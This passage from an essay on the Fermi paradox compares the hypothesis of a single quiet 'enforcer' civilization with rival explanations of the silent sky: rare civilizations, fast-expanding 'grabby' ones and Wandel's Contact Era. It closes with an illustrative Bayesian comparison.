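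A single enforcer would also need its own members to behave alike. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of that year's research, describes work by Lindsey on treating a whole civilization as a "unified rational actor". Political scientists have long criticized this assumption about states, and Lindsey argues that it is probably no better for extraterrestrials. If an enforcer had 100 billion guard posts, somebody at any one of them might stop following the policy.

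If every post decided for itself and a single defection ended the silence, the silence would have a 90 percent chance of lasting only if each post had at most a 1 in a trillion chance of defecting. If neighbouring posts stopped all but one in a thousand defectors, that limit would rise to 1 in a billion. The enforcer also has an advantage over a galaxy of unrelated civilizations, because its posts can run copies of the same program. This would lead them to behave alike, although they would also share any flaw in the program.

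Kipping defends his three-parameter model of expansion partly by arguing that each added parameter is another point where the argument may fail. The enforcer argument has six premises, so it starts at a disadvantage to simpler explanations even if it explains the silence well.

### The other domains in view

An enforcer that controls only our galaxy doesn't explain why other galaxies are quiet. If civilizations are common here, they are probably common there too, and each galaxy has its own first civilization to expand. Those first civilizations would all have to behave alike for every galaxy to be quiet.

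Griffith's search covered about 100,000 galaxies and could have found any where civilizations used most of the starlight. The number of independent founders among these galaxies depends on how many galaxies each domain contains. The table gives the chance that every domain is quiet, first for two fixed probabilities per domain and then for a completely unknown share of quiet founders. In the unknown case, the same averaging as for q gives a chance of 1/(D + 1) for D domains.

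| Galaxies per domain | Radius (million light-years) | Domains | Each 90% likely to be quiet | Each 99% likely | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 | 100,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 0.001% |
| 300 | 60 | 333 | practically zero | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 190 | 10 | 35% | 90% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 420 | 1 | 90% | 99% | 50% |

With 10,000 civilizations in each of these galaxies and no enforcers, a billion civilizations would have to stay quiet. If the share of civilizations that stay quiet is unknown, the chance that all of them would is 1 in a billion. If each enforcer kept a domain of 300 galaxies quiet, the chance would rise to 1 in 334. Enforcers therefore greatly reduce the convergence problem, but they remove it only if one domain covers everything in view. Separate groups within a galaxy, like those in Forgan's simulations, would make the problem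 larger again.

The last column is based on the generous assumption that a universe where 99 percent of founders become quiet enforcers is as likely as one where 1 percent do. If each founder instead had an independent 1 percent chance of becoming a quiet enforcer, even ten domains would all be quiet only once in 10²⁰ tries.

A domain of 100,000 galaxies would solve the problem, but it would be hard to establish if each galaxy produced many civilizations. With 10,000 civilizations per galaxy and six hard steps, the second civilization in the region would appear, on average, about 49 million years after the first. Probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would need more than 400 million years to reach the edge from the centre, so many other civilizations would start their own domains before the probes arrived.

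If there were only one civilization per 100 galaxies, the average head start would be about 490 million years, and a single founder would have a reasonable chance of taking the whole region. But a galaxy like ours would then have only about a 1 percent chance of producing a civilization. A single enforcer could therefore explain the silence of about 1,000 scattered civilizations, but not the silence of a Milky Way with many civilizations.

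Sandberg and colleagues also mention the possibility that we happen to live in a region with the right kind of civilization. They concede that their argument is weaker if our galaxy is not typical. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* raises a similar objection to the idea that loud civilizations fill most of the universe but not our part of it. That idea is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same from everywhere on the largest scales.

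### Vinding's case for quiet rulers

Magnus Vinding, in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, gives several reasons why an old civilization could be near us even though we see none elsewhere. The motive he favors is gathering information, as in Lane's proposal, but mainly about future rivals. A civilization that expects to meet equally advanced ones would want to know how civilizations develop and what they come to value, and the young ones within its reach are the best evidence. This information would be useful for many different goals, so founders with little else in common might seek it.

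Vinding also doubts that all the other civilizations in view would have to be quiet. Suppose there is one advanced civilization for every sphere 300 million light-years in radius, and most of them began to spread within the past few hundred million years. The light now reaching us from the distant ones left before they began to spread. Vinding estimates that a third or more of the civilizations could be loud without our having seen any yet. This holds only if expansion began recently, because civilizations that had been loud for a billion years would be visible across most of the distance that galaxy surveys cover.

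His remaining argument is that most observers could live under quiet rulers even if such rulers are rare, because loud civilizations may leave no room for others, while quiet ones may let many arise. Suppose that only one domain in 100 has a quiet, tolerant ruler, that 1,000 later civilizations arise there, and that none arise in the other 99. Counting the 100 founders, there are 1,100 civilizations, and 1,000 of them live under the quiet ruler. If we reason as though we were picked at random from all of them, we should expect to be among those 1,000.

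This selection effect greatly weakens the objection that the first civilization was unlikely to be a tolerant enforcer. But it applies only to the domain we live in, and gives no reason to expect neighbouring domains to be quiet, since we could exist here even if they were loud.

A civilization that enforces quiet in its own region does not need to convert the whole universe, because loud civilizations could hold other regions. An observer deep inside a large quiet region might see no loud neighbours, but one near its edge would see them clearly.

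### If the hiding has to last only briefly

In *The Fermi Paradox revisited*, Wandel (2022) tries to shorten the time for which civilizations must avoid us. He assumes that life is common, so a planet with only plants and animals is nothing special, and that civilizations with limited resources send probes only to planets with signs of technology. Our radio signals have travelled less than 100 light-years, so few civilizations can know about us.

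For a probe to be here within 100 years of our first signals, it must have come from no farther than

100 / (1 + 1/β) light-years

where β is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, the limit is 9 light-years. If 10,000 civilizations are scattered evenly through the galaxy, the chance that one is so close is about 1 in 12,000.

The chance grows as our signals spread. Wandel calls the time when contact becomes likely the Contact Era. If the galaxy has N civilizations, and N is less than 100,000, it begins at roughly

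(100,000 / √N) × (1 + 1/β) years

after the first radio transmissions. With 10,000 civilizations, a reply by radio becomes likely after about 2,000 years and a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light after about 11,000.

Centauri Dreams reports that under the zoo hypothesis, a ban on contact with us would need to last only a few hundred or a few thousand years if other civilizations are interested only in technological societies. Keeping a rule for that long is much easier than keeping it for billions of years.

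But this shortens only the time that the rule against contact must hold. For billions of years before that, every civilization must also have left the Earth alone for lack of interest. *SETI in 2022* describes Wandel's proposal as one in which extraterrestrials universally wait for radio signals. For that earlier period, the proposal replaces a shared policy of hiding with a shared lack of curiosity about living planets, which must hold for just as many civilizations. Limited resources would explain why they left the Earth alone if each probe took a lot of resources to build. Self-replicating probes remove that reason, since a civilization has to build only one.

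Wandel's distinction is more useful to an enforcer. The enforcer has to restrain possible rivals throughout its reign, but it has to hide from a planet's inhabitants only once they can look for it. Astronomers on Earth have had telescopes for about four centuries. Before that, guards could have crossed our sky now and then with little risk that anyone would understand what they were.

### If civilizations are very rare

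The simplest rival explanation is that there are no other civilizations, so none have to behave alike. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the Fermi paradox depends on treating uncertain numbers as if they were known. Putting a best guess into each part of the Drake equation can easily give hundreds of civilizations, even though some factors, especially the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, are uncertain by many powers of ten.

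"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied to get the fraction of stars with a civilization. If every factor is 0.1, the middle of its range, one star in a billion has a civilization, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars has about 100. An empty galaxy then seems practically impossible. But if each factor takes a random value in its range, about 21 percent of galaxies are empty, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny. With realistic uncertainties, and after taking the silence into account, the paper puts the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe.

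This shows that a silent galaxy should not surprise anyone who was uncertain beforehand, but not that civilizations are rare. If the silence is not surprising, there is less need for an enforcer to explain it. Crawford also suspects that one or more of the biological steps is very improbable. If Mills and colleagues are right that evolution faces no hard steps, the case for rarity is weaker, although the origin of life could still be rare.

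### If loud civilizations are on their way

Hanson and colleagues accept that some civilizations become loud and explain why we might not see them. In their 2021 model, "grabby" civilizations appear at random according to the hard-steps power law, expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others from arising there. The model's only parameters are the exponent of the power law, the rate at which civilizations appear and the speed at which they expand.

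How fast loud civilizations expand matters most for the silence. If they spread slowly, we should see huge altered regions in the sky. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, so they already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen. Hanson and colleagues find that a new civilization is more likely than not to see an empty sky if the others expand at about 75 percent of the speed of light or more. In an example with six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, at most a quarter of new civilizations would see no others.

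"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The model doesn't require all civilizations to behave alike, because it lets civilizations be loud, but it does require loud ones to be very rare, at about one per million galaxies of average size.

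The main evidence for loud civilizations is that humans seem to be early. Small stars last up to 2,000 times longer than the Sun, and under the hard-steps model, advanced life is much more likely on planets that have more time. Unless there are fewer than three steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years, more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today. If loud civilizations soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, that would explain why we are early. A tolerant enforcer does not explain it unless the enforcer eventually stops new life from arising.

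The inference from our early date is disputable. It resembles the doomsday argument, which predicts that humanity will end soon because we would otherwise be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live. Both arguments require us to imagine knowing the history of the universe, or of humanity, but not our place in it. It is unclear what place someone in that position should expect to have. The same reasoning can also be used against the inference. If loud civilizations will fill the universe, most observers will belong to one and live much later than we do, so it is surprising that we are not among them.

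The model also assumes that fast expansion is visible. But probes could get their fuel from planets and leave the stars alone, and a civilization that expects to meet others might avoid drawing attention to itself. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* keeps much of the model but drops this assumption. The model's parameters then limit how common expanding civilizations are, but do little to determine whether anyone could see them.

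Hanson and colleagues allow for quiet civilizations that never expand, but for even one other to have existed in our galaxy, quiet civilizations must outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to one. For 10,000 to have existed here, the ratio must be more than 100 million to one. Something would have to stop nearly all civilizations from becoming loud, and an enforcer might do so. But it would need counterparts in nearly every other galaxy, which raises the problem of separate domains again.

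Adding an enforcer would also undermine the model's explanation for why we do not see most fast-expanding civilizations. Without an enforcer, the ones we could see would already be here. An enforcer that holds its border would keep them out, so they would remain visible. In a domain with a radius of 60 million light-years, light from a loud neighbour that reached the edge 200 million years ago would have crossed the whole domain by now.

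### A small Bayesian comparison

We can combine these considerations with Bayes' rule. We assign each explanation a prior probability and multiply it by the chance that we would see a silent sky if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at the sky we assign a 40 percent chance that civilizations are so rare that no others are in view, a 20 percent chance that they are loud but distant, and a 40 percent chance that they are common. Silence is certain if they are that rare, and has a 50 percent chance if they are loud but distant, provided they expand fast enough.

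If civilizations are common, the sky can be silent either because they all have the same overwhelming reason to stay quiet or because enforcers keep every domain quiet. We give the first explanation a 1 percent chance. For the second, with 333 domains and an unknown share of quiet founders, the chance that every founder chooses to enforce quiet is 0.3 percent. If the chance that they all then succeed is 10 percent, the chance of silence by enforcement is 0.03 percent.

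The first row of the table uses these inputs. In the second, a single domain covers everything in view, and the chance that its founder chose the policy is 50 percent. In the third, the chance of success also rises to 50 percent. In the last row, the chance of success is back to 10 percent, but the prior is 90 percent for common civilizations and 5 percent for each rival.

| Inputs | Rare | Loud but distant | Common, all restrained | Common, enforced |
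|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 79% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| One domain in view | 76% | 19% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| One domain, 50% success | 66% | 17% | 0.7% | 17% |
| One domain, 90% prior for common | 39% | 19% | 7% | 35% |

The size of the domain matters most. Replacing hundreds of domains with one raises the enforcer's probability about 160-fold and makes enforcement about five times as likely as universal restraint. The chance that the founder chose this policy matters nearly as much. With one domain, lowering that chance from 50 percent to 1 percent reduces the enforcer's probability from 3.8 percent to about 0.08 percent.

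Vinding made a similar estimate for a narrower claim, that advanced aliens are now on or around the Earth, whether or not they police anyone else. He gave a 10 percent chance that some civilization could have reached us, a 10 percent chance that it would be here if so, and a 10 percent chance that it would leave no trace if it were here. If none of the reported sightings are genuine, these inputs give a probability of about 0.1 percent, which he considers high enough to deserve attention.

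The self-indication assumption, which favours explanations with many observers like us, could change the results more than any of these inputs. If a single domain contains 1,000 civilizations like ours, and the rare and loud explanations each provide one, the enforcer explanation rises from 3.8 percent to 82 percent in the second row. Universal restraint rises to 16 percent because it would allow just as many civilizations. Anyone who rejects the assumption has no reason to make this adjustment.

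Hanson's sibling planets would avoid the problem of separate domains, because life would be rare in other galaxies. With a 1 percent prior for this situation, a 50 percent chance of the right policy and a 10 percent chance of success, the probability of such an enforcer would end up at about 0.1 percent.
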